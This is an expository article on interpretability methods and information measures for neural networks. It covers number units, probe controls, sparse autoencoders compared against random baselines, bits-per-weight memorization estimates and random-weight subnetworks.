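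The number of face-selective units can be a misleading measure of what a network has learned about faces. Baek's group also trained networks on ImageNet with added face pictures and found fewer face-selective units than before training. But the remaining units were more strongly selective, and the classifier detected faces better. Training on pictures without recognizable faces weakened the units' selectivity and made detection worse.

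### Number units

In 2019, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder reported that a network trained only to recognize objects had developed a sense of number. They gave it 336 pictures of between 1 and 30 items, in three styles that varied the size, shape and spacing of the items. A unit counted as number-selective if its response changed significantly with the number of items (p < 0.01) but not with the style or with the combination of style and number. Of the 37,632 units in the final convolutional layer, 9.6% met this criterion. Each responded most strongly to a particular number of items and less strongly to numbers on either side, as neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex do.

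Zhang and Wu's *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) repeated the test on the same design with random weights. This time 12.8% of the units passed, and their response curves also looked like the monkey's. Zhang and Wu took this as proof that the test was faulty. A few weeks later, Gwangsu Kim and colleagues published their own study of untrained networks and drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that a sense of number can arise without learning. An article from their university, KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021), reports that the responses of these units were enough to compare numbers of items even when the total area or size of the items was misleading.

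Kim's group traced the number units to units in earlier layers whose activity only rises or only falls as the number of items grows. A simplified example shows how these can combine:

| Number of dots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Falling unit | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of both, minus 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A later unit that computes the last row has a preferred number of three, although neither of its inputs does. Random weights combine rising and falling units in many proportions, so some later units will peak in the middle. *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* instead emphasizes repeated filtering and pooling (which summarizes neighbouring responses), suggesting that they can even out continuous properties of the picture.

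Zhang and Wu objected mainly to the sample size. When they used 20 pictures for each combination of number and style instead of seven, only about 2% of the trained network's units passed, and with 80 pictures none did. The share in the untrained network also fell rapidly. They concluded that the number-selective units were a product of the small sample.

This is a serious problem for the original claim, but luck alone can't explain the 9.6%. A threshold of p < 0.01 should let through only about 1% of units that don't respond to number. The collapse probably comes from the other half of the criterion, which a unit passes when the test *fails* to detect an effect of style. Suppose a unit responds mainly to number and slightly to dot size. The test may miss the effect of size with seven pictures per combination, but will probably detect it with 80 and so disqualify the unit. If this is right,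 many of the units did respond to number, but none responded to number alone.

Units can still pass with the larger sample if the network is trained to recognize number. Zhang and Wu trained a network of the same design to name the number of items, and 68.4% of its units passed. About 60% still passed with 100 pictures per combination. Even this network had not learned number in the abstract, since its accuracy dropped from 95.6% to 64.2% when the items varied 50% more in size than in training.

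Counting selective units can also miss information that is there. *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity* (Brandes, Groot and Alhama, 2025) replaced the dots with everyday objects and used 16,000 test pictures. In a network trained to recognize objects, only 0.39% of the units passed the test for selectivity. In a network trained to name the number of objects, the share was 0.05%, or 19 units, all of which preferred either 28 or 30 objects. Yet this second network named the number fairly well. It scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random guessing among the 16 possible numbers would score about 0.06. The paper suggests that the information lies in patterns across many units.

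The trained and untrained networks also differ in which numbers their number units prefer. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reports that the preferred numbers in an untrained network clustered at the two ends of the range, with a third of the number-selective units preferring an empty picture. In a network trained on objects, more units preferred numbers in between, and their responses varied less. Training on objects may therefore have affected number responses, even though many units in the untrained network passed the test.

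Untrained networks can also resemble brains, so the resemblance to monkey neurons does not by itself show that networks learn what brains learn. Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Can visual object representations in the human brain be modelled by untrained...*, compared networks with the human inferior temporal cortex, which helps recognize objects. They measured representational similarity, which is high when pairs of pictures that produce similar responses in the brain also produce similar responses in the network. A version of AlexNet with random weights matched the brain better than the same version after training, and better than the standard trained AlexNet. This was one version of one network, but it shows that a good match with the brain need not come from training.

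### Where a probe's accuracy comes from

Probes add a complication because they learn from labelled examples. Suppose a linguist trains a probe to predict parts of speech from a language model's activations, and it is right 95% of the time. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the current word can memorize that "table" is a noun and "the" is an article. The high accuracy then shows that the activations identify the word and that the probe had enough examples to learn each word's usual part of speech.

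In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to detect when a probe may be memorizing labels. In a *control task*, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so that every "table" has label 7 and every "run" has label 31. The language model can't have learned these labels, because the researcher assigns them after it is trained. A probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorizing its label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For example, a large probe that gets 94% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels has a selectivity of 4 points. A smaller one that gets 92% and 60% has a selectivity of 32 points, so its success on parts of speech is harder to explain by memorization.

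To find out what training added, a researcher can run the same probe on a network with the same design and random weights. A control task can't show this, because both tasks use the same trained network. In 2018, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman found that probes on a frozen random network did strikingly well on grammatical tasks, but that this effect disappeared when the probes had less training data. This fits with memorization, because a random network preserves the identity of each word, and a probe with enough examples can learn which label goes with which word. If a probe reaches 95% on a trained network and 90% on an untrained one, only the 5-point difference is evidence about training.

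The amount of data a probe needs can serve as the measure. In the *description-length* method, which Elena Voita and Ivan Titov introduced in 2020, the score is the number of bits needed to send all the labels to somebody who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. One version avoids describing the probe directly, because the sender and the receiver train identical probes on the labels sent so far. Each new label then takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the current probe assigns to that label.

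Encoding 1,000 yes-or-no labels without using the activations takes 1,000 bits. If a probe guesses at random for the first 100 labels and then gives every correct label a probability of 0.99, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.0145, or about 113 bits. If a probe trained on a different set of activations needs 600 labels to reach the same point, the total is about 606 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate on new examples, but the first needs fewer bits because the property was much easier to learn from its activations. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that this method makes the exact form of the probe matter less, although the researcher still has to choose a family of probes.

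Subtracting a baseline can also hide information. Hewitt's group gives the example of activations that encode the part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as "run". Most words are unambiguous, so a probe that uses only these activations would do worse than one that uses only the word. The subtraction would give a negative result, even though the activations contain part-of-speech information that the word alone doesn't provide.

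One solution, *conditional probing*, trains one probe on the baseline together with the activations and another on the baseline alone. The difference in their performance measures the usable information that the activations add to the baseline. The method was tested on ELMo, an older language model with one layer that represents each word separately and two that use context. With ordinary subtraction, the information about parts of speech fell from 0.20 bits in the first context layer to 0.16 bits in the second. With conditional probing, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20 bits. About half of the apparent loss was information about the word itself, which the probe could have obtained from the layer below. For sentiment (whether a sentence is positive or negative), conditional probing made almost no difference.

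Conditional probing on a word baseline shows that activations contain information from the context, but not that training put it there. The activations of an untrained transformer also depend on earlier words, so a probe trained on them could learn by itself that "run" is usually a noun after "the". To find out what training contributed, a researcher would need to run the same test on an untrained network.

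Some researchers, including Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023) in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, think that limiting the probe is a mistake because a larger probe gives a better estimate of mutual information. They compared probes on a speech model with 24 layers, using recordings of 76 different words. A linear probe extracted the most information about the word from the middle layers, although a layer can't contain more information about the word than the layers before it. When they retrained all the layers after the one being probed as part of the probe, they extracted more from every layer. So the linear probe's peak showed where the information was easiest for a linear probe to extract, not where there was most of it. A researcher who wants to know what a network has learned to make easy to extract still needs the limited probe, along with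 an untrained network for comparison.

### How sparse autoencoders work

A probe can only test for properties that somebody has thought of and labelled. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is meant to find properties without labels. The method assumes that a network represents many more concepts than it has units, by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and using only a few concepts at a time (the superposition hypothesis).

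An SAE is a small network that rewrites a list of activations x as a weighted sum of learned directions:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The d's are the directions and b is a fixed offset. The z's are the *latents*, which measure how strongly each direction is present, and an encoder computes them from x. There are usually many more latents than activations, often 32 or 64 times as many. In the standard version, training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents. Another version, called TopK, keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero.

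Suppose there are only two activations, and the SAE has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could write (3, 4) as three times (1, 0) plus four times (0, 1), or as five times (0.6, 0.8). Both are exact, but the penalty is lower for the second because it uses one latent instead of two, and the latents sum to 5 instead of 7. If many activation vectors lie along (0.6, 0.8), researchers hope that this direction stands for something the network represents.

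An SAE may have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to inspect, so researchers use a language model to inspect them, a method called *automated interpretability*. The model receives passages on which a latent was active and writes a short explanation, such as "names of rivers". Researchers then test the explanation, often by *fuzzing*, in which a language model receives the explanation and passages with certain words marked, and judges whether the marked words are the ones that activated the latent. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

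The score measures how well the explanation predicts when the latent is active, so it concerns information by association. The procedure does not depend on whether the network was trained.

### SAEs on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how much training affects the scores. They compared five variants of each of several Pythia language models, which had between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. Pythia's developers also published the random values that the weights had before training. In the table, *embedding* means the list of numbers a model starts with for each token.

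| Variant | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Step-0 | Original random values | Original random values |
| Re-randomized with embeddings | New random values | New random values |
| Re-randomized without embeddings | Learned | New random values |
| Noise control | New noise each time a token occurs | Learned |

The new random values had the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replaced. In the noise control, the same word has a different embedding every time it appears, so the activations have no consistent relation to the text.

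Heap's group trained separate SAEs for different layers of each model, using 100 million tokens of text. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as activations, with 32 latents active at a time. The group picked 100 latents at random from each SAE and had the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 explain and score them. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random variants overlapped, while those for the noise control stayed near chance. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations followed a similar pattern.

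The kind of random network also mattered. On several measures, the re-randomized variants were closer to the trained model than the step-0 variant was. Heap's group speculates that this is because training changes the overall size of the weights, which the re-randomized variants keep. A researcher who used only the step-0 weights might attribute a gap to learned features when part of it came from the size of the weights.

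The latents themselves did differ between the trained and random models. Heap's group used entropy to measure how widely a latent's activity was spread over different tokens. A latent active only on "Tuesday" has a token entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on the names of all seven days has about 2.8 bits. In the trained models, token entropy rose with depth, so later layers had more latents that responded to a variety of words. In the random models it stayed low, and the latents did not become more complex in later layers.

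This explains how a random transformer can get a high score. Every occurrence of "Tuesday" starts with the same embedding, and the random layers preserve enough of it for an SAE to find a latent for that word. The explanation "the word Tuesday" is easy to write and predicts the latent's activity very well. A latent for sarcasm would be more interesting but probably harder to explain correctly.

However, high token entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is abstract. The noise control's latents had high entropy at every layer because they were active on unrelated words. Only the trained model's latents had both high entropy in later layers and good explanations. Heap's group acknowledges that token entropy is only an indirect measure of abstraction.

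Other experiments found that scores do separate trained from random models. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found a clear difference in one-layer transformers. Heap's results partly agree, since the random variants of the smaller Pythia models also scored relatively low and the gap was narrower for larger models. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones when the text consisted of chess games.

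Heap's group attributes the chess result to a difference between chess and language. A word like "serendipitous" is rare and has a definite meaning, so a method that picks out rare patterns will find meaningful ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, isn't necessarily rare. Another possible reason is that a single move doesn't reveal where the other pieces are, so a model has to combine many earlier moves to work out their positions, whereas a latent for one English word needs no such computation.

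The scores may overlap because SAEs find real structure in a random network's activations, rather than inventing patterns. Heap's group suggests two possible sources of this structure. Text may already consist of many rare elements, which random layers preserve, or the layers may themselves make the activations sparser. In the first case, an SAE on a random transformer correctly describes information about the text, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the transformer had learned it.

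### Random parts in the SAE itself

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran another test, using trained language models but making part of the SAE random. In one baseline, they froze the directions at random values and trained the rest of the SAE. In another, they froze the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each latent is active. In a third, "soft-frozen" baseline, the directions could change but had to stay close to their random starting points. They trained all the baselines on Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens of text.

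The baselines scored close to ordinary SAEs on the standard tests. Their interpretability score was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. Probes for known concepts that used a few latents scored 0.69 with the baselines and 0.72 with ordinary SAEs. On a test of targeted edits to the model's knowledge, the baselines did slightly better, at 0.73 compared with 0.72. If SAEs scored well because they found the model's true directions, freezing the directions should have lowered the scores more.

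The soft-frozen baseline is less random than it sounds, though. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. A direction at exactly 0.8 can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a new direction it has learned. Two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02 in Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 activations per token at each layer. Soft-frozen directions can therefore learn a good deal. Training doesn't change the fully frozen directions, so their results are better evidence that the scores don't depend on finding the right directions.

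Korznikov's group also tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true directions they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them, using some much more often than others. Four types of SAE each accounted for 71% of the variance in these activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common. TopK, the type that Heap's group used, recovered 43%. So an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well with mostly the wrong directions, at least when there are this many true directions and some are rare.

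The experiment by Heap's group shows that a high score is weak evidence that the *language model* learned something. Korznikov's experiment shows that a high score is also weak evidence that the *SAE* found the directions the model uses, even when the model has learned a lot.

### When a baseline matters

For some purposes, an untrained baseline is unnecessary. Suppose a company trains a probe on a language model's activations to detect abusive messages. If the probe works on new messages, it doesn't matter whether the model learned about abuse or merely preserved the words. The company relies only on information by association, and accuracy on new data is the right test of that. The same applies to a latent that is reliably active on computer code.

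To say that the network *learned* to represent abuse or code is to make a claim about information by origin, and the evidence for it is how much the result differs from the baseline of an untrained network. Even a large difference needs careful interpretation, because training may have changed the scale of the activations as well as their content. Comparing the trained network with both its original random weights and a re-randomized version helps to separate these effects. The further claim that the network uses the property to produce its output requires an intervention on the activations.

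Equal scores for the trained and untrained networks are harder to interpret. Training may have had no effect on how the network tracks the property, or it may have changed the network in a way the score doesn't measure. Baek's face units became fewer as detection improved, and Heap's latents had similar scores but responded to different kinds of pattern. A researcher who finds equal scores should therefore try a harder test before concluding that training made no difference, such as whether a "river" latent is also active on passages that describe a river without the usual words.

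## How many bits do the weights hold?

Activations change with every input, so anything a network retains from its training data must be in its weights. It is hard to say how many bits the weights hold. A network with a million 16-bit weights takes up to 16 million bits, or 2 megabytes, to store. But if the network is untrained, a short program and a 64-bit seed (the number that starts a random number generator) can regenerate every weight exactly. None of the bits in its weights are about any dataset, because it hasn't been trained on one.

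### Three counts of the same network

File size is the number of weights times the number of bits per weight. For this network it is 16 million bits before and after training, and it would be the same if every weight were zero.

Entropy is a property of the procedure that produces the weights. If someone tossed a fair coin for every bit, all possible files would be equally likely and the entropy would be 16 million bits. Real initializations favour some values over others, which lowers the entropy. But programs normally use a *pseudorandom generator*, which expands a short seed into a long list of numbers that look random. A 64-bit seed has 2^64 possible values, so this procedure can produce at most 2^64 different networks, and its entropy is at most 64 bits.

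Kolmogorov complexity is a property of the file itself. For a file generated from a 64-bit seed, it is at most the length of the generator program plus the 64 bits of the seed, perhaps a few thousand bits in all.

| How the weights arose | File size | Entropy of the procedure | Kolmogorov complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight set to zero | 16 million bits | 0 bits | Very small |
| A coin toss for every bit | 16 million bits | 16 million bits | Almost certainly about 16 million bits |
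| A generator with a random 64-bit seed | 16 million bits | At most 64 bits | At most the program plus 64 bits |

Someone who received only the file could not tell the last two rows apart. *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* (2009) explains that the output of a good generator has a short description but passes any test that an observer with limited computing power can run. That observer would wrongly put the output's complexity at about 16 million bits.

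If a training run is exactly repeatable, anyone with the training program, the data and the seed can reproduce the trained weights. The Kolmogorov complexity of the weights is therefore no more than the combined length of all three. A network trained on a million bits of data may fill a 16-million-bit file, but if the program and seed are short, its complexity is at most slightly above a million bits.

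None of the three counts separates structure from randomness. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure, called epiplexity, that is meant to do this. The three counts also don't measure how much the weights hold *about* a dataset. The coin-toss network has the highest count in every column but holds nothing about any dataset, even if it happens to contain a smaller network that does some task well.

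### Why one dataset is not enough

The obvious measure of information about a dataset D is its mutual information with the weights w:

I(w; D) = H(D) − H(D|w)

Both terms on the right require a set of possible datasets, each with a probability. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin to choose between datasets A and B, then trains a network on the chosen one. If the two datasets lead to different weights, we can tell from the weights which one the researcher used, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the researcher chooses at random from 1,024 datasets instead, it can be 10 bits. The network trained on A may be the same file in both cases. If A was the only possible dataset, H(D) is zero and so is the mutual information, even if the network can reproduce all of A.

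A company usually has one dataset and one trained network. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, point out that nobody can measure an entropy from a single sample. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, give another reason to consider many possible datasets. An engineer could build one particular dataset into a network's design, and the network would then reproduce the data without any trained weights. There is therefore no minimum number of bits that the weights must hold for a single fixed dataset.

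### Weights as a message

*Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) starts from how changing the weights affects the network's performance on the dataset. A weight contains no information about the task if changing it makes no difference to performance, so an engineer could round it off or replace it with a random number. If a tiny change makes performance much worse, the weight contains a lot of information and has to be stored precisely.

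To turn this test into a number, they minimize a sum of two terms:

average loss of weights drawn from Q + β × KL(Q‖P)

The *loss* is the error that training reduces. P, the *pre-distribution*, assigns probabilities to possible weights, and the researcher must fix it before seeing the dataset. Q, the *post-distribution*, is a second set of probabilities, which the researcher chooses afterwards. It is typically centred on the trained weights, and its width is the amount of disturbance. The KL divergence measures how far Q has moved from P:

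KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(w) log₂ (Q(w)/P(w))

It is zero if P and Q are identical and grows as Q concentrates on a smaller part of P's range. Its value for the best Q is the information in the weights.

Suppose a network has one weight, and P is uniform between −1 and 1. If the loss is equally low for every value between 0.25 and 0.5 and very high elsewhere, Q can be uniform over that interval. The interval is an eighth of the range, so Q(w)/P(w) is 8 within it and the divergence is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, one for each halving needed to narrow the range to that interval. If the computer stores the weight as one of 65,536 evenly spaced values, it uses 16 bits, but 13 of them make no difference to the task.

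The constant β converts bits into units of loss. Widening Q to the interval from 0 to 0.5 would save one bit, so it is worth doing if it raises the average loss by less than β.

This measure solves the puzzle of the seed by assigning 0 bits to the weights of an untrained network. Anyone satisfied with an untrained network's performance can draw their own weights from P, so Q equals P.

The idea of treating weights as a message goes back at least to 1993, when Hinton and Van Camp showed that if β is 1, the sum is the length of a message containing the dataset's labels and the weights. In practice, the weights usually take up most of the message. The labels of 50,000 photographs of ten kinds of object take only about 166,000 bits, while a network that sorts such photographs may have millions of weights. When the weights take more bits than the labels, the number of bits cannot rule out that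 the network has memorized the labels. Partly for this reason, Achille and colleagues care less about the number of bits than about how it changes with β.

### The choice of code

The number of bits also depends on P and Q, which together define a code for the message. If the researcher knows the probability of every possible dataset, the P that gives the fewest bits on average is the average of Q over all the datasets. The average information is then exactly the mutual information I(w; D).

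Without those probabilities, a common choice is to make both P and Q bell curves. The result then depends largely on the *Fisher information*, which measures how much a network's predictions change when its weights change slightly. In at least one experiment, as one would expect, an image network had less Fisher information after learning to sort photographs into a few kinds of object than after learning to sort them into ten.

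However, the two choices can give very different totals. In a toy problem, Achille and colleagues trained a model with a single adjustable weight to estimate the average of 100 random numbers. The weight held about 6 bits when measured by mutual information and roughly 5,800 to 7,200 bits when measured with bell curves. The second figure is far more than computers normally use to store one number, so it can only be a very loose upper limit.

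The paper compares choosing a code to choosing a unit of measurement. The comparison seems too generous, because switching from miles to kilometres never changes which of two distances is longer, whereas changing P can change which of two networks holds more information. If P is a narrow bell curve around the weights of a public language model, a lightly retrained copy of that model will hold few bits, and a network trained from scratch on the same new data will hold many. With a P centred on zero, the order could reverse.

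The freedom to choose P does less harm when the aim is to predict how well a network will do on new data. The PAC-Bayes bound gives an upper limit on the expected error on new examples, based on the error on the training data and a term that grows with KL(Q‖P). The bound holds for any P that the researcher fixes in advance, so a poor choice only makes the guarantee weaker.

With the same noise in its weights, a deterministic network's activations also hold a finite amount of information about the input. Achille and colleagues define the *effective information* in the activations as the information about the input that remains when the weights vary according to Q. The noise then depends on which weight changes the network can tolerate, rather than being fixed by the researcher, although its size still depends on β.

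### What a model helps to compress

Morris and colleagues use a different definition that works for one model and one text. A model contains as many bits about a text as it saves somebody who has to describe that text:

K(x) − K(x|w)

Here K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the text x, and K(x|w) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given the weights w. Random weights don't help describe an unrelated text, so an untrained network again contains essentially no information about x.

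No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but a language model's predictions provide an estimate. Arithmetic coding uses these predictions to compress text, storing a token with probability p in about −log₂ p bits. Suppose a text consists of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Without a model, each token takes 11 bits and the whole text takes 704. If a model gives each correct token a probability of one half, the text takes 64 bits, so the model contains 704 − 64 = 640 bits of information about the text.

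This estimate can miss information that the definition includes. An engineer could hide a compressed novel in the last digits of the weights, where it would barely affect the predictions. A short program could extract the novel, so K(x|w) would be small, yet the model's probabilities for the novel's words would hardly improve. In this respect the estimate is closer to usable information, with the model as the decoder, than to mutual information.

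A model can compress text well without having memorized it. For example, a model that can do arithmetic will compress the sentence "two to the tenth power is 1,024" even if that sentence was not in its training data. Morris and colleagues therefore divide the total into *unintended memorization* (information about the particular dataset) and *generalization* (information about the data-generating process). They separate the two using a reference model that stands in for that process.

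Suppose a sentence takes 300 bits to encode without a model, 100 bits with the reference model and 40 bits with the tested model. The tested model saves 260 bits. The reference model saves 200 bits without special knowledge of the sentence, so 200 of the 260 count as generalization and the remaining 60 as unintended memorization. If the sentence took 130 bits with the tested model, unintended memorization would be zero, because the tested model would save nothing beyond what the reference model saves.

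The split between memorization and generalization depends on the reference. Nobody knows the true process that generates ordinary text, so the researchers used as the reference either a model of the same size trained on all their data or a larger model that compressed the text best. A better reference shifts bits from memorization to generalization, even though the model being tested has not changed.

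### Filling a model with random tokens

To measure the most a model can hold, Morris and colleagues trained small transformers with the GPT-2 design on sequences of 64 random tokens, like those in the example above. Random data has no patterns, leaving nothing to generalize from, so any compression below 704 bits per sequence must come from memorization. The models had between about 100,000 and 20 million weights, and each trained for a million steps on datasets of various sizes.

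The models memorized small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total number of bits stored rose and then levelled off. One model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to roughly 36,000 complete sequences. The total fell on the largest datasets, where each sequence came up less often in training. According to the paper, more training would probably have raised it again.

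The models' measured capacity averaged 3.51 bits per weight with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers. The paper's headline figure is 3.6 bits per parameter, another word for a weight. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers doubled the file size but raised the capacity by only 9%. Individual 16-bit models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 bits per weight. All these figures are lower limits, since training may not find the weights that would store the most.

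When the group used web text instead, memorization again increased until the dataset exceeded the model's capacity. With larger datasets, the models memorized less about individual texts and predicted new ones better. The researchers suggest that a model without room for every example has to share information across examples, which pushes it towards general patterns.

### The sum for a large model

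A current language model may have 8 billion weights. At 3.6 bits each, its capacity would be

8,000,000,000 × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which they put at about 7 terabytes of text. That is nearly 2,000 times the model's estimated capacity. The model could store one bit for every 520 tokens.

Seven terabytes looks low, because it is less than half a byte per token. Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary requires about 17 bits per token, so the text would take up about 32 terabytes. The smaller figure would make more sense for heavily compressed text, which is arguably the fairer comparison. If the capacity estimate is right, a model of this size could hold at most a tiny fraction of its training text word for word, whichever figure is used.

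The estimate for an 8-billion-weight model is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the capacity experiment had about 20 million weights, 400 times fewer. The researchers also trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights, but used them to test how well an outsider could tell which texts were in the training data. The results roughly matched predictions based on the capacity estimate, which indirectly supports it. The researchers did not fill a model of that size with random tokens to see when it stopped storing more.

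An average also hides differences between texts. A model with 3.6 gigabytes of capacity has room for thousands of whole books, and it may store a famous passage that occurs many times in the training data. This calculation therefore cannot settle a legal claim that a model contains a particular work.

### Facts, objects and labels

Allen-Zhu and Li obtained a lower figure by counting only facts. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender. These six attributes take about 47.6 bits per person to encode, plus a few for the name. They trained the networks on ordinary sentences containing these facts, but did not count how well the networks predicted the surrounding wording, such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members".

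Networks with between 1 million and 500 million weights stored about 2 bits of facts per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. After some further training on questions, the networks could answer new ones, such as when a particular person was born, so they had not merely memorized sentences. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 8 had almost no effect on capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per weight.

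A model's capacity for facts also depends on the rest of its training data. When there were seven tokens of useless text for every useful one, and each fact appeared 100 times, capacity fell by a factor of 20. When a special token marked the start of the useful text, capacity fell by only a factor of 2. A model trained on the mixed contents of the web may therefore store far fewer facts than its size would allow.

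Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (October 2026) appeared to overturn the idea of a fixed number of bits per weight in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* They gave one-layer transformers random facts with a subject, a relation and an object, like "Paris, capital of, France", and looked for the narrowest network that could learn every one. The number of facts a network could learn grew exponentially with its width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each token.

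The largest dataset had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities. The object of each fact was one of these entities, which takes about 14 bits to name, so the objects took some 700,000 bits in total. The transformer layer that learned the facts had only 4,617 weights, but the network also had a learned list of numbers for each entity, and these lists made up 99% of its weights. Counting only the layer's weights would give about 150 bits per weight, more than a 16-bit or even a 32-bit number can hold. With all the weights included, the six largest datasets gave between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per weight, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's result.

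The width a network needed depended very much on how it was trained. When Basareh and colleagues adjusted only the learning rate and batch size, as some earlier researchers had, the necessary width grew much faster with the number of facts. To get their best results, they had to search over several other settings and train for up to 40,000 passes through the data.

The lowest recent estimate, about 0.8 bits per weight, comes from Song and Ye's *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026). They adapted the method of Morris's group to networks that had to learn a random label for each input of four random tokens. With 115 possible labels, each one takes 6.8 bits. The networks were tiny, with about 5,500 to 21,000 weights. Training also used two techniques that usually discourage memorization: strong weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, and dropout, which randomly switches off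 parts of the network. Song and Ye report how much these networks stored and do not claim that the design could hold no more.

| Study | What counts as stored | Size of the networks | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Every token of a random sequence | 100,000 to 20 million weights | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Names and facts, but not the wording | 1 million to 500 million weights | About 2 |
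| Basareh and colleagues | The object of each random fact | Up to about 320,000 weights | 2.0 to 2.2 for larger datasets |
| Song and Ye | One random label per example | 5,500 to 21,000 weights | About 0.8 |

Part of the gap between 3.6 and 2 bits per parameter arises because the lower figure counts only the biographical facts. A network trained on biographies also uses capacity to learn how the sentences are worded. The amount of training differed too. Near the limit of its capacity, a model in the random-token experiment saw each sequence more than 50,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for each biographical fact.

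More repetition can't be the whole explanation, though, because the networks that learned random facts were trained on each one up to 40,000 times and still stored only about 2.2 bits per weight. They were also held to a stricter standard, since a dataset counted only if the network got every object right, whereas the random-token experiment also counted partly memorized sequences. A network that got 95% of a larger set of facts right might have stored more bits in total.

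These differences matter when someone uses one of the figures to calculate something else. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the sizes of closed models from the facts they store, treats 3.6 as a refinement of the earlier figure of 2 and adopts a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight. Suppose tests show that a closed model stores 14 billion bits of facts. The model would need 7 billion weights at 2 bits per weight, or 3.9 billion at 3.6. Only the figure of 2 comes from an experiment on facts in sentences, and it assumes that each fact appears about 1,000 times. If most of the facts appeared only 100 times, the estimate would rise to 14 billion weights.

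## What is already in a network before training?

An untrained network holds 0 bits about any dataset, at least by the measure that treats weights as a message. Some researchers still say untrained networks contain something useful, and they make two different claims. One is that part of the network, with its random weights, already solves some task. The other is that a network's *architecture* (its design, including which units connect to which and what function each unit applies) makes it favour some functions over others, whatever its weights are.

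### Subnetworks that work without training

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, kept every weight at its random starting value and searched for a subset of the weights that could classify photographs. Their algorithm, edge-popup, gives each weight a score. In every layer, the network uses only the weights with the highest scores (the top 30%, for example) and treats the others as zero. Training changes the scores and leaves the weights alone:

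new score = old score − α × g × z × w

Here w is the weight, z is the sending unit's activation, α is the step size, and g measures how much the loss rises when the receiving unit's input rises. Suppose a connection has a weight of 0.5 and its sending unit has an activation of 2, so the connection would add 1 to the receiving unit's input. If a higher input would lower the loss, g is negative and the connection's score goes up. Connections outside the current subset also get new scores, so they can return later.

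The largest test used ImageNet and a Wide ResNet-50, an image network with 69 million weights. The search found a subnetwork with 20.6 million of those weights that classified 73.3% of the test photographs correctly. ResNet-34, a smaller network with 21.8 million trained weights, also scored 73.3%. This match required all the weights in a layer to have the same size, with only their signs chosen at random. With random weights from a bell curve, the subnetwork scored 68%. The full Wide ResNet-50 scored 78.1% after normal training.

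Theorists have since proved that such subnetworks must exist if the random network is large enough. According to *LotteryCodec* (2025), Malach and colleagues gave the first proof in 2020 for fully connected networks, but their random network had to be polynomially larger than the target network it was meant to imitate. Later proofs work with much smaller random networks. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) cites a proof by Pensia and colleagues that, for a target with width n and depth l, a random network twice as deep and wider by a factor of order log(nl) contains a subnetwork that approximates the target.

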